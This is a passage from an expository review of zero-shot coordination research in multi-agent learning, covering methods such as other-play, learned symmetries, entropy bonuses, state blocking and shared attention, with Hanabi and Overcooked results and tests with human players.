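A tie-break might also be acceptable if it came from a bias that designers already share. Treutlein and colleagues suggest a preference for simplicity, which could justify repeating after a match. But with only two levers, "repeat" and "switch" are about equally simple to state, so which counts as simpler depends largely on how designers measure simplicity. A better reason, based on the table of lever games, is that repeating after a match works with any number of levers, while switching works only with two. A designer who wanted one rule for the whole family of games would therefore choose to repeat. The same reasoning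 doesn't settle who should move after a mismatch in the asymmetric game.

Muglich and colleagues move towards a more formal account, in which designers agree on a learning rule but not on random seeds. The rule is other-play with a chosen set of transformations, which may include more than the game's exact symmetries. This set divides policies into classes whose members can be transformed into one another. Muglich and colleagues give two criteria for choosing the set. Each class should be varied enough to prepare an agent for the partners it may meet, and a transformation should not turn a good policy into a poor one.

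If the second criterion holds perfectly, independently trained agents score on average no more than the best other-play return when they meet, and they match it only if all the best policies belong to one class. The difference is the return lost because of ties between classes, which is 0.5 in the two-stage lever game if training finds each class half the time.

Muglich and colleagues point out that these criteria are not sufficient. Designers could choose transformations that leave one favoured policy unchanged and scramble all the others. That policy would form a class of its own and both criteria would be met, but the designers would have agreed on a solution in advance. Muglich and colleagues exclude this by requiring that the choice not be tailored to a particular problem. Treutlein and colleagues' random network meets that requirement because it can score policies in any game, so only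 the ban on sharing seeds excludes it.

Muglich and colleagues' own method also fails in the two-lever game. It searches for transformations that relabel actions and observations, and none of these turns "repeat" into "switch". Allowing a separate relabelling in each round would put both policies in one class, but agents would then have to prepare for partners of either type. Repeating would score 0.5 with half of them and −0.5 with the other half, which on average is no better than choosing at random throughout. For their agents to score 0.5, the designers need some shared reason to prefer one policy, and the rules of the game don't provide one.

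## How far have newer methods taken coordination without labels?

Other-play needs a list of a game's symmetries, and its agents can still adopt conventions that treat every label alike but are incompatible with each other. Several newer methods are designed to fix one or both weaknesses. In Hanabi, agents trained with the best of these methods play almost as well with a stranger as with a familiar partner. Results in other games are much less consistent, and part of the improvement there may have little to do with labels.

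### Averaging over relabellings

An other-play agent has to learn from examples that colours are interchangeable. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues guaranteed it in 2022 by changing the network. In Hanabi, their program runs the network on several versions of the same situation with the colours permuted, translates each answer back to the original colours and averages the answers. If f(a, τ) is the network's score for action *a* after history τ, and G is the set of permutations, the averaged score is

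f̄(a, τ) = (1/|G|) Σ<sub>φ∈G</sub> f(φ(a), φ(τ)).

Applying a permutation from G to the input only changes the order of the terms in this sum, so the result is exactly equivariant with respect to G. This works only if applying two permutations from G in turn always gives a permutation in G.

Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues averaged over 5 or 10 of the 120 colour permutations to save computing time. The averaging also works on agents that have already finished training. With 10 permutations, it raised the cross-play score of Hu and colleagues' 2020 other-play agents from 15.32 to 16.48. Averaging wouldn't change an exactly equivariant network, so these agents had not fully learned the symmetry. Off-belief learning agents, which already played well with strangers, improved from 23.77 to 23.89.

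The plain self-play agents improved only from 2.52 to 3.61. Averaging habits that differ greatly from colour to colour can produce nearly random play, and random play is perfectly equivariant. So besides equivariance, an agent needs a good way of playing that still works when the colours are relabelled.

### Learning symmetries by playing

*Expected Return Symmetries* requires only that a relabelling turn good policies into good policies; it no longer has to leave the rules unchanged.

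The definition starts with policies that choose actions by the softmax rule at a fixed temperature, valuing each action as if everybody follows the same policy. Let Π* be the set of these policies that score highest in self-play. A relabelling φ of actions and observations is an *expected return symmetry* if

φ(π) ∈ Π* for every π ∈ Π*.

The softmax rule matters because a policy that always takes its best action never reaches many situations. A relabelling could scramble its behaviour there without changing its score, and a stranger might lead it into those situations. A softmax policy gives every action some probability, so it can reach them itself, and scrambling its behaviour there lowers the score.

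Every ordinary symmetry φ meets this definition. Because φ leaves the rules unchanged, working backwards from the end of the game shows that each action has the same value under π as its relabelled counterpart has under φ(π). The two actions therefore have the same softmax probability, so φ(π) is also a softmax policy, with the same return as π.

Not every expected return symmetry is an ordinary symmetry. In one small game, two players each choose 0 or 1. They earn a reward of 1 immediately if both choose 0, the same reward a step later if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. Swapping 0 and 1 changes when the reward arrives, so it isn't an ordinary symmetry. But the total reward is the same, so the swap turns one optimal convention into the other and is an expected return symmetry.

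A larger set of symmetries rules out more conventions, but it can also discard a difference that strangers could have used. In this example, two designers could agree to take the option that gives its reward sooner and score 1 every time. Once other-play treats the two options as interchangeable, no policy can average more than 0.5.

Muglich, Forkel and colleagues find these symmetries by playing the game, without using its rules:

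1. A designer trains several self-play policies from different random seeds and then freezes them. In Hanabi there were six.
2. The program picks two actions to swap and trains a small network to relabel what the agent observes. The network's reward is the score of the relabelled policies. If the swap exchanges "hint red" and "hint blue", for example, the network has to learn to exchange red and blue cards as well.
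3. The designer keeps the relabellings that best preserve the score, 11 of them in Hanabi, and uses them in other-play.

Extra terms in the training encourage relabellings that undo themselves when applied twice and that still work when combined with others. Besides relabelling colours, the search can try swapping a colour hint with a rank hint.

The table gives the results for two-player Hanabi, with five agents trained by each method.

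| Training | Own partner | Other agents, mean | Other agents, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm | 24.04 | 4.02 | 0.12 |
| With other-play, all 120 colour permutations | 23.81 | 8.61 | 8.14 |
| With other-play, 11 learned relabellings | 23.74 | 21.64 | 22.03 |

Eleven approximate relabellings did far better than 120 exact ones and barely reduced self-play performance, which again suggests that colour codes are only part of the problem.

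The search takes a lot of computation. In Hanabi, it covered 64 randomly chosen swaps, each with 2.25 billion steps of play. The outcome also depends heavily on which policies the designer trains at the start.

The second large test used *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025), which extends the kitchen game Overcooked. In the original game, two cooks move around a grid, put ingredients in pots and deliver dishes. In the new version, each cook sees only part of the kitchen, and sometimes only one of them knows the recipe. In one layout, learned symmetries raised the average cross-play score from 6.74 to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from 162.33 to 27.81.

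So the gap shrank mainly because the agents became much worse with their own partners. Their score with strangers was still about a tenth of what self-play agents earn with familiar partners. The comparison was with plain self-play, so it doesn't show that learned symmetries are better than ordinary ones in this game.

### Keeping agents unpredictable during training

A much simpler change worked better in Hanabi. Many training programs reward an agent slightly for being unpredictable, so that it keeps trying different actions. The usual measure of unpredictability is *entropy*,

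−Σ<sub>a</sub> π(a | τ) log π(a | τ),

which is largest when all actions are equally likely. The program multiplies it by a coefficient α and adds it to the ordinary reward. Forkel and colleagues proved that for every game there is a threshold for α above which training leads to the same policy from any starting point.

A game with two equal levers shows why. The players earn 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. If each pulls the left lever with probability *x*, then the left lever is worth *x* and the right lever 1 − *x*. With the entropy bonus, training can come to rest only where

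x = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2x − 1)/α)).

When α is 0.25, this has solutions near 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98. Training moves away from the middle one, so some runs learn "nearly always left" and others "nearly always right". When α is 0.5 or more, the only solution is *x* = 0.5. The bonus for staying unpredictable then outweighs the benefit of favouring a lever, so no convention can form.

As in off-belief learning, a unique solution has to be equivariant, because if relabelling changed it, the relabelled version would be a second solution.

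An agent trained in this way still takes many poor actions, so after training it always takes the action to which it assigns the highest probability. This preserves the symmetry, and the agent can play well as long as the good actions have the highest probabilities, even if only by a small margin.

The proof covers an idealised case where the policy has a separate adjustable number for every action in every possible history, and training continuously follows the exact direction of improvement. An earlier version of the theorem also covered training in separate, noisy steps, which is closer to practice. Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part and withdrew it, though they still expect it to be true.

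The bonus also has to reward unpredictability only in the current decision. If agents get credit for future unpredictability too, they have a reason to steer towards situations with many options, which can encourage them to break a symmetry.

In the Hanabi experiments, Forkel and colleagues used a standard algorithm and compared a low coefficient (0.01) with a higher one (0.05, or 0.08 for five players).

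| Players | Low entropy: own partners | Low entropy: agents from other runs | High entropy: own partners | High entropy: agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

A network that processes public and private information separately raised the five-player cross-play score to 23.59. Two-player agents trained with different coefficients were almost perfectly compatible if both coefficients were high and fairly close, so designers don't have to agree on an exact value. Networks without memory needed much higher coefficients.

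These results also make it harder to judge the other methods. The standard algorithm scored 15.45 with unfamiliar partners here, even at low entropy, but only 4.02 when Muglich, Forkel and colleagues used it as their baseline. Ordinary training settings can evidently affect scores as much as a method designed for coordination.

High entropy helps when the best option for strangers also scores well with an unpredictable partner. In the three-action game used earlier to illustrate other-play, each of the first two actions is worth 1/3 on average with a random partner and the safe third action is worth 1, so training favours the third. Forkel and colleagues found that runs settled on it once α passed a value between 1.0 and 1.2.

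The ten-lever game has the opposite structure. Against a nearly random partner, each lever that pays 1 is worth slightly more than the 0.9 lever, so above the threshold the unique policy gives each of the nine equal levers a higher probability than the tenth. An agent that takes its most likely action under this policy pulls one of the nine and matches a stranger one time in nine. Off-belief learning fails in this game for much the same reason.

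High entropy also doesn't break the tie between repeating and switching in the game with two levers and two rounds. Above the threshold, the only policy repeats half the time and earns 0 on average, while designers with a shared tie-break can earn 0.5.

Results in larger games have been mixed. In some Overcooked kitchens, cross-play kept improving as the entropy coefficient rose to 0.50, whereas earlier work had used 0.1 at most. But in Yokai, the gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar partners closed only when entropy was so high that the agents could no longer learn to play effectively.

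### When the problem is an unfamiliar situation

Two agents can have a low cross-play score without having incompatible conventions. Gessler and colleagues demonstrate this with a variant of the cat-and-dog game. Alice sees the pet and presses any one of several buttons, which lights one of two bulbs. Whichever button she presses, Bob can identify the pet from whether the bulb's number is odd or even, so the players have nothing to agree on.

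Self-play agents still failed with strangers, because each Bob had seen only the few bulbs his own Alice used. A Bob who trained with an Alice pressing buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

Gessler and colleagues then tested whether the same problem explains the failures in the original Overcooked. They paired independently trained agents, recorded the situations that arose, and used these as starting points for further training. Each agent still trained only with its own partner, so it could not form conventions with the others. In a kitchen called Counter Circuit, the average cross-play score rose from 59 to 140, and in Forced Coordination from 138 to 193, close to the self-play score of 200. A sizeable gap remained in Coordination Ring, where agents scored 269 with their own partners and 198 with others. Gessler and colleagues concluded that Overcooked is unsuitable for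 testing zero-shot coordination, so they built a new version.

This complicates the results of state blocking. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the method mainly in the original Overcooked. The program trains practice partners that lose reward for coming near chosen situations, such as standing in a particular part of the kitchen. They must find other ways to do the task, so blocking different situations produces different habits. The main agent trains partly with these partners and partly with copies of itself. As training goes on, the program less often blocks situations that the task requires, such as picking up a plate.

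In one test, four agents start in the same cell of a small grid with four goals, and their reward rises with the number of different goals they reach. They can divide the goals among themselves in 24 ways. Agents trained by self-play scored 990.0 with their own partners and 77.4 with strangers, while agents trained with state blocking scored 982.0 and 957.2. The agents see each other throughout, so one that has practised with many kinds of partner can probably learn to take whichever goal the others leave free.

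In Counter Circuit, state blocking raised the cross-play score from 32 to 168. Without the blocked partners the score was 38.3, and without copies of the main agent it was 68.6, so the agent needed both. Kang and colleagues had 40 people play with the agents. With these players, state blocking outscored the other tested methods in all five kitchens, and it caused the fewest collisions per delivery.

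State blocking prepares an agent for more kinds of partner, whether they differ in their conventions or only in the routes they take, but it doesn't remove labels. Its gains in Overcooked are weak evidence about conventions, because many failures in that game come from unfamiliar situations. The four-goal test is better evidence, but Kang and colleagues didn't compare their method with other-play in either game, so it is unclear how much they could have gained simply by relabelling the goals.

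### Letting partners see each other's attention

All these methods try to prevent harmful conventions or prepare agents for them, but that isn't enough when nothing in the game distinguishes the options. People in this situation often look at the option they intend to choose and check where their partner is looking. Benintendi and colleagues built a version of this for AI agents, called Mutual Attention for Zero-Shot Teaming (MATE).

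They tested it first in their five-card game, the Card Alignment Game. Before choosing a card, each player has seven steps in which they can point to cards, but neither sees the other's pointing.

MATE adds three things to a standard learning algorithm:

- **Relabelling.** The agents train with other-play, which in the card game shuffles both colours and positions.
- **Shared attention.** Each agent's network produces a map showing how much weight it gives to each part of the image. At every step, an agent receives its partner's map from the previous step as an extra layer of its own image. In training, the program first translates the map into the agent's own relabelled view.
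- **Attention to objects.** During training, a detector marks where the relevant objects are. The program adds up an agent's attention on each object and rewards the agent for attending to whatever its partner will focus on soon.

The last part has a simple formula. Let p(e) be the share of an agent's attention on object *e*. The target q(e) is proportional to η<sup>δ(e)</sup>, where δ(e) is the number of steps until the partner next focuses on *e*, and η is a number below 1. The training penalty at each step is

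−Σ<sub>e</sub> q(e) log p(e),

which is smallest when p equals q. For example, suppose η is 0.9 and the partner is focusing on card A now and will turn to card B in two steps. The weights are 1 and 0.81, so the agent should give about 55% of its attention to A and 45% to B. It can't see the future during play, so it has to learn to predict its partner's focus from the maps it receives.

Benintendi and colleagues did 48 training runs in the card game. Random choice matches one time in five, and other-play stayed at that level even when agents played with their own partners. Agents trained with plain self-play matched perfectly with their own partners but did no better than chance with strangers. High-entropy training did not beat chance with strangers at any setting, and neither did an earlier method that rewards partners for attending to the same place. MATE agents matched 87.2% of the time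 with their own partners and 82.3% with strangers. Their attention gradually converged on one card during the episode.

All three parts of MATE were necessary. Without relabelling, agents performed perfectly with their own partners but at chance with strangers, because they used the shared attention to support a private convention. Without the partner's map, MATE did no better than other-play. Agents given the map but not trained to focus on objects also stayed at chance.

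Much of MATE's advantage comes from information that the other agents didn't have. If the players could see each other's pointing, they could start by pointing at random. After a mismatch, each could choose at random between the two cards just pointed at, and after a match, both could stay with the matching card. They would then choose different cards in 0.8 × (1/2)<sup>7</sup>, or about 0.6%, of games. MATE does much worse than this, though Benintendi and colleagues didn't test visible pointing. Still, agents that received attention maps without the extra training failed to use them, so having access to a signal doesn't guarantee that agents will learn to use it.

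The second test was a game in which two agents had to stand by the same apple to collect it. There were eight apples and only 50 steps, so the agents lost time if they headed for different ones. MATE scored 0.460 with its own partners and 0.446 with strangers, compared with 0.356 and 0.229 for plain self-play. Of the methods tested, MATE scored highest with both kinds of partner.

The third test used an OvercookedV2 layout in which only one cook knows the recipe and the other has to infer it from the ingredients the first carries. These scores are averages over 12 runs, included only where the papers' text reports them.

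| Method | Own partner | Strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 167.6 | 104.2 |
| Other-play | not given | 116.8 |
| High entropy, best setting for strangers | not given | 125.3 |
| MATE | 143.3 | 132.2 |

MATE's lead here is uncertain because the high-entropy average has a standard error of 14.4, about twice the gap between the two averages. MATE also did worse with its own partners than plain self-play did. Shared attention has little chance to help in this layout, because the cooks' views overlap in only 262 of 400 steps, and then usually by just 11 of the 50 cells each can see.

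MATE also requires more agreement between designers than the other methods. Each agent must produce attention maps and send them to the other at every step, in a form the other can use. Training also needs a detector for the objects that matter, which somebody has to choose. All the partners in these experiments were AI agents, so it is not known whether people would understand the learned signal.

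### Labels in the input format

Other-play scored 116.8 in this kitchen for Benintendi and colleagues, whereas Gessler and colleagues had originally reported 47 in the same layout. Both teams relabelled the two recipe ingredients in the same way, but they gave the agents different images. Gessler and colleagues placed each cook's view at its true location on a grid of the whole kitchen and left the rest blank, while Benintendi and colleagues cropped the image and centred it on the agent.

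They found that with the original images, agents formed extra conventions tied to fixed positions in the kitchen. Relabelling the ingredients did not prevent these, because the grid in effect labelled every position too, and the relabelling left those labels unchanged. Benintendi and colleagues credit the improvement in their own experiments to the new images, but they cite the 47 only as a reference point and don't treat the two scores as directly comparable.

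The problem is harder to avoid in agents built on language models, because their input is words. Hayler and colleagues gave such agents the cat-and-dog game and changed only the description, keeping the payoffs identical. When they renamed the signals from "light on" and "light off" to "red light" and "blue light", OpenAI's GPT models became more likely to remove the barrier, the safe choice for strangers. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, became less likely to remove it. Translating the whole description into German also changed how some models played.

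A designer can't easily shuffle every word in a prompt, so Hayler and colleagues tried an instruction that all developers could share. The instruction is to avoid any action that relies on a convention that an equivalent one could replace, or on roles that the players could swap. Agents that chose each move directly then consistently removed the barrier. Across nine small games, the instruction reduced coordination failures in six for Grok 4.1 Fast and five for GPT-5.2. It helped much less when the models wrote a complete program for playing the game.

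The instruction can also make agents too cautious. In games where partners need to form a convention as they play, the agents kept choosing the safe option instead. Hayler and colleagues expect off-belief learning to fail in the same way.

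## Do agents trained to ignore labels play well with people?

Most of the scores reported so far come from pairing programs with other programs, but researchers care about them partly because they hope the results will carry over to people. When Hu and colleagues introduced other-play in 2020, they called cross-play a "cheap proxy" for a method's potential with human players. They argued that if agents from separate runs of one method can't play together, they are unlikely to play well with a person. They treated a high cross-play score as necessary for playing well with people, which leaves open whether it is enough.

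A year later, Hu and colleagues made a stronger claim in their paper on off-belief learning. They wrote that the method's gains in zero-shot coordination (ZSC) translate directly into better play with people, and that this validates the "ZSC hypothesis". Their evidence came from a program that imitates people. The only test with real people at that point was the small one in the 2020 paper.

### The 2020 test

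Hu and colleagues recruited 20 people from a board game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each person played one game with an other-play bot and one with a self-play bot, in random order, and the researchers told them nothing about either. Some decks are much harder than others, so two people played each deck, one with each bot.

People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot, with standard errors of about 1.2. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the other-play bot and in 85% with the self-play bot. On the matched decks, the other-play bot won 15 comparisons, tied 2 and lost 3. If the bots were equally good, a result this favourable to other-play would occur about four times in a thousand.

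The difference is therefore probably real, but other-play may not be the only cause. The self-play bot came from Hu and Foerster's earlier work. The other-play bot was the best of 12 new models, trained with the auxiliary task on a system that generated experience twice as fast. The test also included only one bot per method, and other-play models can differ greatly.

If a team lost its last life, the averages count the points it had at that moment. Under the published rules, nearly half of the games with the other-play bot would have scored 0. Hu and colleagues mention one earlier bot, written by hand to play with people, that averaged about 15 with them. The other-play bot roughly matched that average without a hand-written strategy, although the two bots played with different people.

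The self-play bot's results also count against the idea that cross-play predicts success with people. The bot scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, and the other-play models averaged 22.07 with each other. That gap of about one point grew to more than six when the partners were people. The two cross-play scores aren't strictly comparable, because the other-play models also differed from each other in network design, which makes coordination harder.

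### Clone Bot

Testing with people is slow and expensive, so for their 2021 paper Hu and colleagues built a bot to stand in for human players. They trained a network on 240,954 two-player games from the website Board Game Arena to predict each player's next move. The bot, called Clone Bot, plays the move the network predicts is most likely. They also made a three-player version from 113,900 games.

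| Method | Two players: agents from other runs | Two players: Clone Bot | Three players: agents from other runs | Three players: Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play (2020 models) | 2.52 | 0.83 | not given | not given |
| Other-play | 21.77 | 8.55 | 17.36 | 12.18 |
| Level-k reasoning | 17.17 | 13.03 | not given | not given |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.85 | 13.56 | 20.41 | 13.10 |
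| Level 2 | 23.24 | 16.03 | 22.50 | 14.09 |
| Level 3 | 23.68 | 16.54 | 22.85 | 13.96 |
| Level 4 | 23.76 | 16.76 | 23.02 | 13.88 |

In the two-player game, each higher level of off-belief learning scores better with both agents from other runs (cross-play) and Clone Bot. Cross-play scores predict scores with Clone Bot less reliably when comparing different methods. Other-play beats level 1 by almost a point in cross-play but scores 5 points less with Clone Bot. It also scores lower than level-k reasoning with Clone Bot, despite scoring much higher in cross-play. With three players, cross-play improves by half a point from level 2 to level 4, while the score with Clone Bot stays about the same.

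Other-play's poor result probably has more to do with its agents' convention for ranks than with colour labels. Suppose the red 1 and red 2 are on the table and your partner has just drawn the red 3. You could say "3" or "red" to get them to play it. Other-play agents nearly always learn to name the rank.

Only one of the 12 other-play models from 2020 had learned to name the colour. The five models from 2021 scored only 4.05 with the bot made to hint by colour. These five scored 22.81 with the rank-hinting bot, but that score is less impressive because the bot was one of the five.

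Clone Bot uses both kinds of hint, depending on the situation, so an agent that mostly knows one kind will often misread it. Level 4 of off-belief learning mixes them similarly. Hu and colleagues trace this mixture to level 1, which names the colour or the rank first depending on which is more likely to leave the partner with a playable card. Level 2 learns to recognise the pattern, and later levels strengthen it. People may have developed a similar mixture for similar reasons, but the experiment doesn't test that.

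Clone Bot is an imperfect stand-in for a person. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that it scores 21.01 with a copy of itself, whereas the people in a dataset of about the same size from the same website averaged 15.88. Clone Bot always chooses the most likely move, which removes many of the slips that real players make. An unusual partner can also lead it into positions that rarely occur in human games, where it has had little chance to learn what to do. A low score with Clone Bot may therefore mean that it failed to imitate a person, even if a real person would have played well with the same partner.

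### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

Dizdarević and colleagues tried to fix this weakness with what they call human proxies. They first trained networks to imitate the players in their collection of more than 100,000 two-player games from hanab.live. Each network then practised with itself, with a penalty for drifting away from the original imitation. The quantity to minimise was

L = (1 − λ) L<sub>game</sub> + λ D,

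where L<sub>game</sub> is the usual training loss, which falls as the agent plays better, and D measures how far its move probabilities have moved from those of the imitation. For the two-player proxies, λ was 0.3 or 0.2.

The pure imitations scored zero in 11% and 18% of their games, and the finished proxies did so in 0.1% or less. The proxies averaged 22.55 and 22.97 points when playing with themselves. They still predicted 63% of the moves in unseen human games, 3 and 8 percentage points less than the imitations.

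In the challenge, a candidate agent plays 1,000 games with the proxies, which stay on the organisers' server so that nobody can train against them. Designers may learn from 1,858 released two-player games. The table shows the first two-player results. A game scores zero if the players lose all three lives.

| Method | Human games available | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | 22 |
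| Best response to an imitation of people | 1,858 | 19.41 | 20 |
| Best response to a varied population of self-play agents | None | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 | 19 |
| Imitation, then practice with a penalty for drifting | 1,858 | 12.76 | 15 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 14 |
| Imitation alone | 1,858 | 2.12 | 0 |
| *For comparison:* best response to an imitation | Full collection | 22.59 | 23 |
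| *For comparison:* the proxies themselves | Full collection | 22.76 | 23 |

Off-belief learning uses no human games, yet it beats every method that had only the small sample of them. With the full collection, an agent trained as a best response to an imitation of human players scores about 1.5 points more than off-belief learning. Reasoning from the rules can therefore be the better choice when there is little data on the people an agent will meet, but it loses that advantage when data is plentiful.

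Other-play's median of 19 is much higher than its mean, which suggests that it usually plays quite well with the proxies but sometimes loses everything. It beats self-play by almost 4 points. The 7-point gap between other-play and off-belief learning is harder to interpret, because the other-play agent's network had no memory, while the off-belief agent was an existing model with memory.

The three-player results did not include an off-belief agent. Other-play scored 12.87 and self-play 6.34. The best score, 14.62, came from DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025 that is now well behind the leading ones, though it played only 100 games. In the two-player game, its score rose from 5.43 to 9.91 when its instructions included a description of the H-group conventions its partners followed, which nobody could work out from the rules.

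These results come from play with imitations of people, and Dizdarević and colleagues leave tests with people themselves to future work. Fukushima and Puphal later found that networks trained on human games kept the conventions that people share with off-belief agents but lost those specific to people, including the finesse. An off-belief agent's inability to respond correctly to a finesse would do little harm with a partner that seldom attempts one, so tests with imitations may make such agents look more compatible with people than they are.

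### Larger tests with people

The 2022 experiment by Hu and colleagues shows how much a bot's score can change when it plays with real people instead of an imitation of them. They recruited 56 players of varied skill and paired each anonymously with a human expert and with two bots trained on human games. One bot was a best response to an imitation of human players. The other, piKL3, used a better model of human play, a penalty for unusual moves and some searching ahead during the game.

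The plain best-response bot had scored 23.19 with the imitation it trained on but averaged 16.73 with the 56 players. piKL3 averaged 17.18 and the human experts 14.54. The standard errors are 1.3 to 1.5, so the lead over the experts is suggestive but uncertain.

The experts' scores depended heavily on their partners, averaging 23.14 with other self-described experts and 9.12 with beginners. Having learned the game from other people evidently doesn't make someone good with every human stranger. The experts shared a few well-known systems of conventions, and both bots did worse with them than another expert did.

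Neither bot in this experiment ignored labels. Hu and colleagues left out methods that use no human data because those methods scored about 16 with a similar imitation of human players, compared with about 23 for the two bots, and because they considered the comparison unfair. But the bots had trained with models of the same players, and the plain best response lost more than 6 points when it played with real people. The gap between these methods and the bots could therefore be smaller with people, and only a direct comparison would show whether it is.

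A score may not reflect what people think of their partner. Fukushima and colleagues cite Siu and colleagues (2021), who found that people preferred Hanabi bots with hand-written rules to bots that had learned by trial and error, even though the scores were similar.

Older games with hand-written bots suggest one reason why a partner whose hints carry only their literal meaning can be hard to play with. Fukushima and colleagues analysed 2,040 games in which people played with one of three such bots. Two of the bots chose each hint to prompt a particular action from the person. The third, called Outer, chose hints only to give useful information.

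When people played a card immediately after a hint, the play failed about 8% of the time with the first two bots and 31% with Outer. People seem to have read Outer's hints as suggestions to play, although many of the cards it pointed out weren't playable. A level-1 off-belief agent chooses its hints more carefully than Outer, because it accounts for what its partner can do with them. But it can't account for people reading more into a hint than the facts it contains.

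### What Hanabi can show about labels

In Hanabi, other-play shuffles only the colours. Ignoring the differences between colours could hurt an agent's play with people only if people use those differences to coordinate. People can do this. When Mehta and colleagues asked people to name the same colour as a stranger, 59% said red. But players have little reason to do it in Hanabi, because they take turns and see each other's moves, so they never have to pick the same colour at the same moment. If the red 1 and the blue 1 are both playable, whoever moves first can choose either, and the other player can adjust.

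None of these studies reports whether people favour one colour when two are equally good. Some indirect evidence suggests that any such preference matters little. When Hu and colleagues shuffled the colours in the human games used to train Clone Bot, its score when playing with itself rose from 19.93 to 21.01, and from 13.07 to 17.46 in the three-player version. If human play depended heavily on particular colours, shuffling should have destroyed useful patterns. But shuffling also gives the network up to 120 versions of each game to learn from, which could outweigh that loss. The higher scores also show only that Clone Bot plays better, not that it resembles people more closely.

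Clone Bot, the proxies in the challenge and the basic human model in the 2022 experiment all learned to imitate people from games with shuffled colours, so none of them could pick up a human preference for particular colours. Tests with them therefore can't show whether an agent that ignores colours would lose points with people by missing such a preference.

Hanabi players use a card's position in the hand. In a finesse, the partner plays a card from an agreed position, and Fukushima and colleagues list playing the newest card as another possible convention. Position isn't purely a label in Hanabi, because it shows when a player drew the card and so which hints it could have received. But players notice position and rely on it, and the other-play agents in these tests could still use it. The difference those agents ignored is one that people seldom need in Hanabi.

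The results could be very different in a game where labels matter more. With Gneezy and Rottenstreich's photographs of one famous man and three unknown women, an agent that considered only the payoffs would match a person 25% of the time, while one that chose the man would match 90% of the time. In the Trento game, other-play would choose the €9 circle, which only 13.5% of the students chose.

These are calculations from games between people. Tests that pair people with trained agents in such games are much rarer than tests in Hanabi. Kang and colleagues had 40 people play Overcooked with their agents, but many failures in that game come from unfamiliar situations. A human test in the hint-guess game, where people can use visible similarities between cards, is more relevant.

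## Can an agent keep only the asymmetries that people notice?

A *human-salient asymmetry* is a difference between options that doesn't affect payoffs but that people reliably notice and expect others to notice. For example, one option might be a famous man and the other three unknown women. Other-play discards these differences along with all others that don't affect payoffs, while self-play may use any difference, including ones no person would think of. To keep only the human-salient differences, an agent needs to know which ones people notice. The rules of the game don't contain that information, so it has to come from the designer, the way the network represents the game, observations of people, or human language.

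### Choosing which relabellings count

A designer can shorten the list of symmetries used in other-play. Suppose nine identical levers stand in a row, and two players earn 1 if they pull the same one. The result depends on which relabellings the agents train with.

| Relabellings | Best policy | Score in training | Score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every permutation of the levers | All policies do equally well | 1/9 | 1/9 |
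| Left-right reflection only | Always pull the middle lever | 1 | 1 |
| None (ordinary self-play) | Always pull the same lever, whichever it is | 1 | 1/9 on average |

If reversing the row is the only symmetry used, an agent that always pulls the leftmost lever has a partner that pulls the rightmost lever half the time, so it earns 1/2 on average. The same is true of every other lever except the fifth, which is in the middle and stays in place when the row is reversed. Other-play agents therefore learn to pull the middle lever in every run.

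The solution is fragile. In a row of ten levers, reflection moves every lever, so the agents can earn at most 1/2. Any of the five mirrored pairs, such as the two end levers or the two middle levers, lets them earn 1/2, but agents that settle on different pairs never match. Treutlein and colleagues identified this kind of tie.

Noticing an extra difference can also make coordination harder. Suppose the third of the nine levers is red. If the agents train with every permutation that leaves the red lever in place, they all learn to pull it and earn 1. But if the designer wants them to notice position as well as colour, the list of relabellings is empty, because reflection moves the red lever. Training then becomes ordinary self-play, with nine possible conventions. A person would probably consider only the red lever and the middle one, but a list of relabellings can't capture this because it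 records only which differences people notice, not which they find most obvious.

In *Hidden symmetries and focal points*, the game theorists Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2013) study a general version of this idea. They call the way a game is presented its *frame*, and represent the information in the frame by a symmetry structure consistent with the payoffs. Their focal points respect this structure, and players choose among them by a "meta-norm" that isn't specific to the game. For the painted row, such a norm would have to determine whether colour takes priority over position.

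Aharon and colleagues give a similar condition in their study of language models. They group a game's solutions so that two solutions are in the same group if the relabellings can swap them. In the unpainted row of nine levers, the groups are four mirrored pairs and the middle lever alone. Players can agree if exactly one group has a single member, or if several do and the players rank the same one of these highest.

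Neither work trains agents, and the training methods described so far don't choose relabellings by what people notice. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues used every permutation of the colours, assuming that players have no side information about the colours. Muglich and colleagues expanded the set of relabellings rather than narrowing it. Treutlein and colleagues also look for the right set of symmetries, but they consider only solutions based on the game's abstract structure.

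A designer could use data about people to decide which relabellings to include. The students in Trento had only a weak tendency to pick the left-hand circle, so an agent that treated left and right as interchangeable would coordinate with them almost as well as one that didn't. The designer would need similar evidence for each kind of difference, and evidence from one game or group of people might not apply to another.

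### Letting the network compare cards

People sometimes notice a resemblance between an action and something they can see. *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a customer who shares no language with a shop assistant and waves a red hat to ask for strawberries instead of blueberries. Without an agreement, most people would expect the red hat to mean the red fruit. A code in which it meant blueberries would work just as well if the two had agreed on it beforehand.

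Ma and colleagues study this with a card game called hint-guess. A hinter and a guesser each hold five cards, and each card has a number from 1 to 3 and a letter from A to C. Both players can see both hands, but only the hinter learns which of the guesser's cards is the target. The hinter shows one card from their own hand, and the guesser tries to choose the target. Both earn 1 point if the chosen card has the same number and letter as the target. Random play scores about 0.28 rather than 0.2 because a hand can contain duplicates.

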